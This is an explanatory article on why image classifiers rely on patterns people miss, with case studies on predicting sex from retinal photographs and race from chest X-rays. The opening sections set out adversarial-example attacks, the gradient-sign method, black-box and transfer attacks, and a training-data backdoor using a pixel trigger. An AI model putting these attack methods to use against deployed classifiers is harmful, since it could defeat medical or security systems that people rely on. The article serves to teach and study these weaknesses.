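# Why machine-learning classifiers detect patterns people do not notice, and how attackers exploit the difference

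## How a classifier finds a pattern and how an attacker uses it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a hospital classifier might sort X-rays by whether they show a fracture. In machine learning, engineers collect examples labeled with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers fit the labels as closely as possible, so nobody writes the sorting rules. The finished classifier often depends on patterns that people, even experts, do not notice in the same inputs. That is a large part of what makes classifiers useful, but it also lets an attacker change the pattern the classifier uses without changing anything a person would look at.

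Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that they could make a neural network misclassify every image they tried by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently found a similar method the same year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Similar attacks on simple spam filters go back to 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US standards agency NIST.

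### What training looks for

A feature is any quantity that can be computed from the input and used as evidence for a class. It can be the brightness of one pixel, the number of times "free" occurs in an email, or a combination of thousands of pixels that has no name. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) describes a two-class classifier as a weighted sum of features. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The last step of a neural network works the same way. Its earlier layers compute the features, and training adjusts both those layers and the weights.

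Training a classifier means choosing the weights that minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. Suppose the two classes are labelled +1 and −1. To compute the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues give, one multiplies each example's score by its label, averages over all the examples and reverses the sign. Raising the weight of one feature slightly reduces this loss at a rate equal to the average product of the feature and the label, which measures how well the feature predicts the class. Training therefore raises the weight when that average is positive and lowers it when it is negative. Nothing else about the feature enters the calculation, including whether a person could see it or a doctor would think it relevant. The losses engineers use in practice are more complicated (for instance, they level off once the classifier is confident), but they have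 no term for these things either. A classifier of animals gives weight to a tail or a pair of ears only because it predicts the label, and for the same reason it gives weight to an equally predictive texture that nobody could name.

A study of knee X-rays shows how far this can go. Researchers used images from a large osteoarthritis project to train models to predict whether a patient abstained from beer or from refried beans. Dartmouth Health, the hospital system where one of the researchers works, says the models did so with "surprising levels of accuracy", while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critical essay on the language of AI, calls the accuracy on beans moderate. Eating beans is not thought to leave a visible mark on the knee, so the models learned to use something else in the images that correlated with diet. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts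 the label in the available data but is not what the task is about.

Given enough features, some will match the labels by luck, and a network can find associations even in random numbers. Engineers catch these coincidences by testing a classifier on examples they kept out of training, where the chance matches no longer hold. But a shortcut still works on the new examples as long as they come from the same source as the old ones, so a good test score is weak evidence that a classifier has learned the intended pattern.

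The simplest test score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but many of the studies on medical images report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing, according to *Classification*, a page of Google's machine-learning course. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the threshold, such as the score above which an email counts as spam. People set that threshold differently depending on how much they mind losing a real email. A classifier with an AUC below 0.5 ranks worse than chance, but its scores still carry information about the class, so swapping its answers can make it useful.

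### Ten thousand weak measurements

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an artificial example, slightly simplified here, that shows the whole mechanism with numbers.

Suppose each input consists of 10,000 measurements. Each measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +0.03 for inputs of class A and −0.03 for inputs of class B, so it is nearly all noise. The noise in each measurement is independent of the noise in the others.

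A classifier that answers A whenever a single measurement is positive is right 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. If it instead answers A whenever the sum of all 10,000 measurements is positive, it is right 99.87% of the time. The signal grows in proportion to the number of measurements, so the sum for class A centres on 10,000 × 0.03 = 300. The noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, to 100. The sum therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction. The AUC rises from 0.517 for one measurement to 0.99999 for the sum.

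An attacker then shifts every measurement by 0.06 against the true class, down for A and up for B. Each shift is about a seventeenth of the noise in the measurement it alters, but 10,000 of them move the sum by 600. The sum for class A falls from around +300 to around −300, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. An altered input of class A has exactly the same statistics as an unaltered input of class B, so no better way of combining these measurements would restore accuracy.

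| Measurements added up | Accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.06 in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

A classifier becomes accurate by combining many pieces of weak evidence. The more accuracy it gains this way, the more errors an attacker can cause with the same small change to the input.

The attack depends on the direction of each shift. If the attacker moved each measurement by 0.06 up or down at random, the shifts would mostly cancel like the rest of the noise, and accuracy would drop by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar effect with handwritten digits. A classifier still identified 51% of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, but it identified none correctly after changes about a sixteenth as large that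 were chosen to mislead it.

Training would find such a pattern without much data. Suppose an engineer sets each weight to the average product of that measurement and the label over 1,000 labelled examples. With so few examples, about 17% of the weights have the wrong sign, but the classifier is still right about 98% of the time on new inputs because the errors in the weights also cancel. With only 100 examples, it is right about 81% of the time.

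The original version of the example also includes one plain measurement, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. A shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that used only this measurement would be safe from the attack. But ordinary training does not produce such a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier, trained on similar data with slightly stronger signals (0.04 instead of 0.03), is more than 99% accurate without an attack but less than 1% accurate under one.

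How much the sum helps depends heavily on whether the measurements are independent. As Alvarez (2011) points out in a review of how human vision averages, averaging helps more when there are more measurements and less when their noise is correlated. If every pair of the 10,000 measurements had a correlation of 0.01, the sum would be right only about 62% of the time. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the number of pixels in an image overstates the number of independent clues.

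### The gradient-sign step

In the example the attacker's recipe was obvious, since every measurement pointed the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general version. Take a linear score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the inputs and the w's the weights, and let the attacker change each input by at most e. To push the score up as far as possible, add e wherever the weight is positive and subtract e wherever it is negative. Each input then contributes e times the size of its weight, and the score rises by

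e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 10,000 weights of 1 and e = 0.06, the total change is 600, as in the worked example. If the weights keep the same average size, the total grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any single input stays at e. An attacker can therefore change the total more in a large image than in a small one, without making the changes more visible.

A neural network has no single list of weights connecting pixels to the answer, so the attacker uses the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Training already computes gradients with respect to the weights, and the same procedure gives the gradient with respect to the input with little computation. The attacker keeps only the sign of each value in this gradient, multiplies the signs by e and adds the result to the image.

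Goodfellow and colleagues first tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when e was a quarter of the range from black to white. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. To a human observer, the pattern of signs did not look related to 3s and 7s. On GoogLeNet, a large network for classifying photographs, a step the size of the smallest brightness difference in an ordinary 8-bit image was enough to change the answer for a sample picture. The networks often gave wrong answers with high confidence. One digit network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

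From this they concluded that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions. This explanation has not held up well for deep networks. It requires a network to be linear near an image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the original and altered images lay in different linear regions, with more bends along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. The formula is therefore exact for a linear classifier but only a rough guide for a deep one, although the attack still works on deep networks. The part of the explanation about features seems to hold up better. In the models analysed in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack depends only on the non-robust features,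 the predictive ones that a very small change can reverse.

### Why people miss the pattern

Classifiers sometimes detect patterns that are too faint for people to see, such as a difference of one brightness level out of 256. Szegedy and colleagues had to magnify their changes tenfold to make them visible in a printed figure. Magnification works reasonably well when a faint pattern is in one place.

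Enlarging any one of the 10,000 measurements in the worked example would only produce larger noise, because the evidence is spread over many measurements and a person would have to add it up. People do pool evidence to some extent. Alvarez describes experiments in which observers judged the average size of a set of objects more accurately than the size of any one of them. But *Exaggerated groups*, a study of this kind of averaging, discusses a survey of 20 experiments in which the number of items that observers effectively used grew only a little faster than the square root of the number on display. By that rule, a person faced with 10,000 measurements would use between 100 and 200 of them and be right 62% to 67% of the time. This estimate goes well beyond the data, since the largest displays in the survey had not many more than 1,000 items and observers typically saw them for a fraction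 of a second. Even if it is well off, though, a person would still fall far short of the 99.87% accuracy that comes from using all the measurements.

People see other patterns but disregard them because they seem irrelevant. A chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, is easy to see on an X-ray, and a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for detecting shortcuts, lists the drain among the documented cases in which a model used something other than the disease. In another, the identity of the scanner served as a stand-in for hip fracture. A radiologist ignores the drain because she knows it is not part of what a collapsed lung looks like. Shortcuts can be hard to detect by testing a model. *Mask of Truth* covered up parts of medical images and tested the classifiers again. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts on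 chest X-rays but none on photographs of the eye, and the paper warns that a model can use the right region of an image but the wrong feature within it.

Finally, a pattern may lie in a format that people do not normally read. Someone who opens a PDF sees the page on the screen, not the file's internal structure, and hardly anybody reads the bytes of a program or a log of network traffic. A classifier processes all of these as numbers, as it does any other input.

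These reasons often overlap, and they affect what people can learn to notice. One sentence can teach someone about the chest drain, but people may be unable to learn a pattern spread over thousands of pixels, however much they practise, unless a computer does the adding. The reasons also affect how an attacker can hide a change. People don't see changes to a faint or scattered pattern, whereas they may see a change to something they consider irrelevant and still not suspect anything.

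### Where an attacker can act

NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. A classifier adds some points that ordinary software lacks, because it learns its behaviour from data.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it. The shift of 0.06 was evasion, and so is a spammer's rewording of an email. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes the training data so that the resulting model makes mistakes. Training gives weight to anything that predicts the label, so the attacker can add a feature that does. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker adds a small square of white pixels to some training images that have the desired label, and the trained model then gives that label to any image containing the square. This kind of poisoning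 is called a backdoor, and it requires access to both the training data and the later inputs.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know everything about it, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. Biggio and colleagues treat this as a minimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the input with the lowest "malicious" score within a fixed distance of the original. They advise the attacker to get the score well below the threshold, because a defender could catch an input that barely passes by moving the threshold slightly.

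A black-box attacker can only submit inputs to the classifier and read its outputs, but can still estimate the gradient by varying an input and watching how the scores change. Some methods need only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

The attacker may not need to experiment much on the target. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who collects similar data, has the target label it where possible, trains a stand-in classifier on the result and attacks the stand-in. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, the same method works against decision trees, which have no gradient to compute. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small networks for handwritten digits. They altered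 images to fool one network, and a second, smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused no errors in the second network. They also found transfer between networks that had no training examples in common.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the data, since two models that learn the same task are likely to pick up similar features, including the fragile ones. The example with 10,000 measurements supports this explanation. If two engineers each train a classifier as described above, using separate sets of 1,000 examples, both classifiers are right about 98% of the time. An attacker who knows only the first classifier's weights then shifts every measurement by 0.06, using the sign of each weight to choose the direction. The first classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.2%, and the second's drops to about 26%, even though the attacker has never queried it. Keeping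 the weights secret therefore helps somewhat, but an attacker who can gather similar data can achieve most of the same effect by training a substitute classifier.

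## Telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye clinics routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The picture, called a fundus photograph, shows the optic disc, a pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the arteries and veins that branch out from it. It also shows the macula, a darker area used for detailed vision, and the fovea, a small pit at the macula's centre. Doctors check these photographs for signs of diabetes, glaucoma and other diseases, but they did not think anyone could tell a patient's sex from one.

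In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues tested whether a neural network could estimate heart-risk factors, including sex, age, blood pressure and smoking, from photographs of the retina. They trained on 1.78 million photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. On patients held back from training, the AUC for sex was 0.97 in both collections. The networks also estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average, but did much worse on smoking, with an AUC of 0.71. The work appeared in a journal in 2018 and surprised many eye doctors.

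Some later papers, including *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age* (2025), report the network's AUC of 0.97 as 97% accuracy, which overstates how often it is right. If the scores for each sex follow bell curves of equal width, a network with that AUC labels about 91% of single photographs correctly.

### Doubts and repetitions

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) complained in a letter to a journal, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that still nobody had replicated the result and that the Google team had neither shared the network nor explained it in detail. Eye doctors were guessing at what the network used. Most of the guesses were anatomical, such as the thickness of the optic nerve head, though someone also suggested traces of mascara.

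The mascara idea was a joke, but makeup can affect a classifier's predictions. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) later studied a classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye. Thicker eyeliner made it more likely to predict the condition, probably because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. Networks can also pick up on how someone took the picture. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large pretrained retinal models are sensitive to the retina's size and position in the frame.

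Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs and put it online. It was right 82.9% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.91 under the same bell-curve assumption. Putting the network online addressed the complaint about secrecy, but a shortcut found only in UK Biobank photographs would have helped their network as much as Google's.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, tested a classifier on photographs from another centre. They were clinicians and wrote no code; a Google service designed and trained the network automatically. They used 173,819 UK Biobank photographs of 84,743 people (the abstract gives 84,743 as the number of photographs, but the tables show otherwise). On later UK Biobank photographs, the AUC was 0.93 and the accuracy 86.5%. On 252 photographs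 from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%.

Nearly all of that fall came from diseased eyes. The classifier was right on 85.4% of the 144 Moorfields photographs with a healthy fovea, which is about as good as on UK Biobank, but on only 69.4% of the 108 with a diseased fovea. So it worked fairly well on photographs from a different site, although both sites used cameras from the same manufacturer. It was also right on 77% of 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, so whatever it used was still present in them.

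Other groups then found the pattern in different populations. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of nearly 10,000 Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore and reached an AUC of 0.87 per photograph and 0.94 per person. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from a Swiss university hospital's files, regardless of disease or picture quality, and reached 0.80. According to a 2022 review, *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, most studies tested only on data from the same source as their training data, where the AUC was typically above 0.95. One model tested on four outside collections scored between 0.80 and 0.91.

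A quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain all these results. The figure of 0.97 is less certain than the effect, and probably describes good photographs from sources similar to the training data.

### Measurements people can name

Dieck's letter took its title from the paper it was answering, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, in which Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) tried to tell sex from measurements an eye doctor would recognise. They photographed one eye of each of 112 healthy volunteers and measured the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina around it. A regression, which adds up the measurements with a fixed weight for each, reached an AUC of 0.78. Women tended to have a more oval disc, more green and blue around it, and an upper artery that ran closer to the fovea.

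The difference between 0.78 and 0.97 is not a reliable measure of how much of the evidence has no name, because Google also had about 16,000 times as many photographs as the regression used. With little data, a network can lose its advantage. In 2023 Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on 3,306 photographs. Its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, both below what the regression had achieved with 112 eyes.

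Using data from more eyes has not improved the regression much either. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.80 from 42 measurements on 1,653 eyes. The comparison is rough because the participants were older and came from a different population, but it suggests that the regression is now limited mainly by the list of measurements it uses.

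| Work | Material for training | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 photographs | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 photographs | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 photographs | 0.87 per photograph, 0.94 per person |
| Munk and colleagues | 102,720 photographs | 0.80 |
| Delavari and colleagues (2023) | 3,306 photographs | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Yamashita and colleagues (2020) | named measurements, 112 eyes | 0.78 |
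| Yamashita and colleagues (2026) | named measurements, 1,653 eyes | 0.80 |

The gap shows that those 42 numbers leave out much of the evidence, but people may still be able to describe the rest. The regression received an average colour for each of nine small circles, whereas a network receives every pixel and can combine them in ways that a weighted sum cannot. Some of the missing evidence may come from finer measurements of the same familiar anatomy.

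Yamashita's group favours the explanation that many weak features add up, as in the example with 10,000 measurements. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, photographed 109 Japanese schoolchildren every year. The AUC for telling boys from girls was 0.56 at age 8.5 and 0.46 a year later, both close to guessing, then rose to 0.66 and to 0.73 at 11.5. At that age, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and two or three would be expected to by chance. The regression did better when it included the measurements that were not significant on their own.

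The timing matters more than the count because these were the same children each year, and the difference appeared at about the age when puberty begins. A camera artefact probably would not produce that timing. However, the groups are small, and the dip below 0.5 shows how much such numbers can fluctuate.

### Which part of the eye

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps, which colour the parts of a photograph that contribute most to the network's prediction. Three ophthalmologists looked through 100 of them without knowing what the network was predicting. For sex, they marked the optic disc as highlighted in 78% of the maps and the vessels in 71%. However, the maps came from smaller networks that the team trained for the purpose, not from the ones that scored 0.97.

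Removing part of the picture is a more direct test. Dieck and colleagues slid a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the classifier's score changed. Covering the area around the disc strongly affected the score in 80% of them, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. Betzler and colleagues found 649 photographs in their test set that happened not to include the disc, and on those the AUC was only 0.69. They also describe *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction* (Kim, Noh and colleagues, 2020), in which digitally erasing the fovea or the vessels lowered the AUC. In a hand-checked sample from Munk and colleagues, the classifier was right in 145 of 206 cases where both disc and macula were visible, and in 25 of 54 where they were not, which is no better than chance.

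So the optic disc matters, and the fovea probably does too. The poor results on diseased foveas are weaker evidence for the fovea's role, because an illness that damages the fovea may also alter the rest of the retina.

None of these tests shows how the disc differs between the sexes. Dieck and colleagues checked several explanations and dropped most of them. One was that women might have a patchwork of light-sensitive cells, because they usually have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one off at random. People with Turner syndrome have a single X and therefore no patchwork, yet the network classified 33 of 36 photographs of them as female. The researchers also marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs and found that their sizes and positions overlapped heavily between the sexes. The angle between certain vessels did differ.

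Lang and colleagues instead trained an image generator to redraw a photograph with one attribute stronger or weaker, then checked how the classifier's answer changed. When the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, showed through more clearly, the classifier was more likely to answer "male". The experts who reviewed the pictures were cautious about this result because earlier research had suggested the opposite. They suspected something specific to the dataset, such as a difference in short-sightedness or pigment between its men and women. But the Japanese measurements agree with the classifier, because boys had more of the striped look that visible choroidal vessels produce. Yamashita and colleagues have also found that the more "masculine" a retina scores, the longer the eye tends to be, in both men and women, so the networks may partly be detecting eye length.

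### Teaching the pattern to doctors

Once Dieck and colleagues had a feature that people could see, they put a quiz online. They explained the vessel angle, gave participants 50 practice photographs with feedback and then tested them on 50 more. The average score among the 210 participants was 54%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The best participants scored about 70%, but with 210 people answering only 50 questions each, luck alone would produce a few such scores.

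Delavari and colleagues studied the question more systematically in 2023, leaving out every eye with signs of disease so that the network could not exploit illnesses that are more common in one sex. To look for clues to what the trained network had learned, they used heat maps and a procedure that changes the pixels of a photograph step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". This procedure is essentially the attacker's calculation from the gradient-sign method, with extra constraints that make the result something a person can understand. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, while in the "female" versions the disc faded.

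The researchers treated these pictures as a source of hypotheses, not as explanations. They formed 14 that they could test by measurement, for instance that men's vessels have more branches or that the ring around the disc is darker in men. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs the network had never processed, and nine showed a significant difference between the sexes. They then tested those nine on 400 more photographs, and five were significant again. Men had a greater total length of vessels, more branches, more branching points, more of the upper outer quarter covered by vessels, and a darker ring around the disc.

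The second round was necessary because the difference between men and women was much smaller than it had appeared in the first. In the first 100 photographs, men averaged 371 branching points and women 327, a difference of about one standard deviation. In the next 400, men averaged 349 and women 333, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With a difference that small, someone who was shown one man's eye and one woman's, counted perfectly, and always chose the eye with more branching points as the man's would be right about 58% of the time.

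Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs were then shown 100 pairs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They took the test again after about 15 minutes of training, consisting of a short presentation on the features followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback.

| | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
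| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists improved by 14 percentage points. The abstract reports this gain as d = 2.63, which is very large by the usual standards. This statistic divides the gain by the spread between people, so it is large here because the participants all had similar scores, not because they became good at the task.

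The AUC measures how often a classifier picks the man from a pair of one man and one woman, so the doctors' scores on that task can be compared directly with the networks' scores. The doctors improved from 0.52 to 0.66, about the same as the small network the features came from and far below Google's 0.97. Delavari and colleagues suggest that the doctors had learned everything that could be learned from the small network.

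That may not be quite right, because the five features don't seem strong enough. Even if they were independent, measuring all five perfectly would give about 65% accuracy on such pairs, and three of them are nearly the same thing, so a little over 60% is more realistic. The test photographs may have shown the differences unusually clearly, or people may have learned something else from the feedback that nobody has written down. The participants took only one test after training, so it is not known whether the skill lasts.

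Years of reading retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older experiment on sorting day-old chicks by sex, which was thought to need long experience. Novices who learned the one distinguishing feature soon matched the professionals. Unlike with chicks, finding the features is only part of the difficulty with retinas, because people who know them still miss most of what a large network can use.

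### Diabetic eyes and a score for sex

The same group then applied the method to eyes damaged by diabetes. For *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) selected 2,967 photographs of such eyes, matching the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs reached an AUC of 0.72, and one pretrained to identify sex from healthy eyes reached 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. In the group's earlier work on healthy eyes, they had highlighted the same areas for both sexes.

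From this they hypothesize that diabetes may damage the retina differently in men and women, and that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula. But their 2023 paper mentions another team's network for which the disc was the best evidence that a patient was male and the macula the best evidence that a patient was female. That study was not about diabetes, so the split may have little to do with the disease.

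Yamashita and colleagues (2026) turned their regression into a "fundus sex index", which runs from 0 for the most masculine retina to 1 for the most feminine. On the Japanese island of Kumejima, men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group, so many men score higher than many women. Women with high blood pressure scored slightly higher than women without it (0.68 against 0.63), and so did women with diabetes (0.74 against 0.64), though only 27 women had diabetes. When the researchers included all the factors in one regression, only sex remained significant, so the link with disease is weak so far. They also suggest, without data, that men in professions such as nursing might have more feminine retinas.

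### What a shared photograph gives away

Hospitals share retinal photographs for research after removing names and other personal details. In Japan, a national database sends anonymised eye images to the National Institute of Informatics for developing medical AI (NII, 2023). The institute says in its announcement that such images can reveal age, sex, smoking and blood sugar. Until about 2017, someone checking a photograph for personal information would have had no reason to worry about most of these details.

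Even if a dataset's sex column is deleted, a classifier can still infer sex from the photographs. Sex alone only halves the list of people a photograph might belong to, but an approximate age shortens it further, and adding a clinic's name or a date makes the patient easier to identify. Munk and colleagues note that European data-protection advisers already count retinal patterns as biometric data, unique to a person, and argue that hospitals need to keep reassessing what "anonymised" means as models improve.

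If a disease is more common among the men in the training data, a medical classifier can raise its estimate for any eye that looks male, even when the patient's sex isn't one of its inputs. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in 3,000 people in Qatar in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*. A doctor reviewing the classifier's answers could not spot the influence by eye, since even trained ophthalmologists are wrong about a third of the time when they compare a male and a female retina side by side. The doctor would also have trouble predicting when the classifier fails. Earlier heat maps had already highlighted the fovea, but Korot and colleagues had to test their classifier on diseased foveas to find out how much worse it did on them.

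A hospital could in principle hide a patient's sex before sharing a photograph by adapting the procedure that Delavari and colleagues used to change the pixels in their pictures. Without the constraints that make the changes visible, the procedure could shift a classifier's prediction towards the other sex, while the photograph would look the same to a doctor. But this would mislead only classifiers similar to the one it was designed against. The vessels and the optic disc would still be there, and anyone with enough altered photographs and the correct labels could train a new classifier on them.

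## Telling a patient's race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary neural networks to identify a patient's race from a scan with very few mistakes. Their paper, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, describes a widely held but unspoken belief among radiologists that this was almost impossible. Eye doctors had assumed roughly the same about telling a patient's sex from the retina.

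The main experiments used three collections of chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients in total: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. On new patients from the collection they were trained on, the networks reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99. On the other two collections, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the hospital and the racial group. The method also worked on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and less well on mammograms (0.81). Radiologists do no better than chance at the task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. However, nobody trains them for it, and practice did help the ophthalmologists with retinas.

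The labels were the races patients reported for themselves. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category and point out that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. They compared Asian, Black and White patients, leaving out Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded that group in different ways. A high AUC therefore means that something in the image correlates with how patients identify themselves. The correlation could come from the body or from how hospitals take X-rays of different people.

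### Looking for a stand-in

The networks might have recognised something simpler that differs between the groups, such as weight or disease. Gichoya and colleagues tested several such factors by having a model predict race from each one alone.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
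| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray itself | 0.94 to 0.99 |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the image does. But a single number such as body-mass index is a poor summary of what an X-ray shows about someone's build, just as 42 measurements were a poor summary of a retina. A better test is to compare patients who are similar on the factor in question. Among patients with similar body-mass index, the networks still had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, and among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, 0.91 to 0.95. The researchers also considered bone, because Black patients have denser bones on average. When they cut off the brightest part of each image, where bone appears, the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95, but they could not check how much bone remained visible.

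A network trained on Boston images with the same mix of diseases in each racial group scored only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. The paper lists this figure without comment. Balancing the groups may have left too little training data, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest. The abstract says the detection "is not due to proxies", but the discussion says a combination of such features could be partly responsible, which seems closer to what the tests support.

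### Filters, blur and crops

Gichoya and colleagues then damaged the images to find out where the signal was. Their most striking tests used frequency filters. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, patterns of light and dark stripes with different spacings and directions. Widely spaced stripes, the low frequencies, make up the broad shading, such as dark lungs beside a pale heart. Closely spaced stripes, the high frequencies, make up edges and fine texture. A filter splits the image into these waves, removes some and adds the rest back together. A low-pass filter keeps the broad shading and produces a blurry picture. A high-pass filter keeps the fine detail, and the picture fades towards an even grey.

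The researchers give each filter's size as a diameter. In the usual convention, a low-pass filter of diameter 10 keeps only waves that repeat up to five times across the picture, and a high-pass filter of diameter 100 removes waves that repeat fewer than 50 times. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the diameter fell to around 10, when little but smudges remained. Networks trained on high-pass images did well up to a diameter of about 100, when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

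The classifier could still predict a patient's race after a high-pass filter removed the broad shading from the X-rays, and also when a low-pass filter removed the edges and fine texture instead. The signal is therefore not confined to either the low or the high frequencies.

The information about race is also spread across much of the image. The team divided the images into a three-by-three grid and found that removing any one square made little difference to performance. A network given only one square usually did almost as well as one given the whole image, though some squares contained little information about race. Networks had a lower AUC when given only the lungs or only the rest of the image, but they did better with the rest than with the lungs.

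A single square, one ninth of the image, usually did almost as well as the whole, so the nine squares must largely contain the same evidence. If each square had contributed equal, independent evidence and together they gave an AUC of 0.98, one square alone would have scored only about 0.75, assuming bell-curve scores like those in the example of the 10,000 measurements. The classifier therefore seems to rely more on some general property of the picture, such as the texture of tissue or the way the equipment renders shades of grey, than on a long list of separate anatomical clues.

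Noise and blurring did more harm, reducing the AUC to 0.74–0.80 and 0.64–0.72 respectively. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels had little effect, and the networks did better than chance even at 4 by 4. Gichoya and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that noise does not mitigate the ability to detect race, since a fall from 0.97 to 0.74 is large. But no treatment that left a useful X-ray removed the signal.

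### Is it the patient or the machine?

An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found a much weaker effect. Gichoya and colleagues report that its AUC for race was 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79) on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients at one institution. Jabbour's team first trained the network on other X-rays and then adjusted only its last layers to the new data, which Gichoya and colleagues suggest may have lowered the score. This seems plausible, because later researchers who trained only a new last layer also got much lower scores than those who trained a whole network for race. The small dataset probably also lowered the score.

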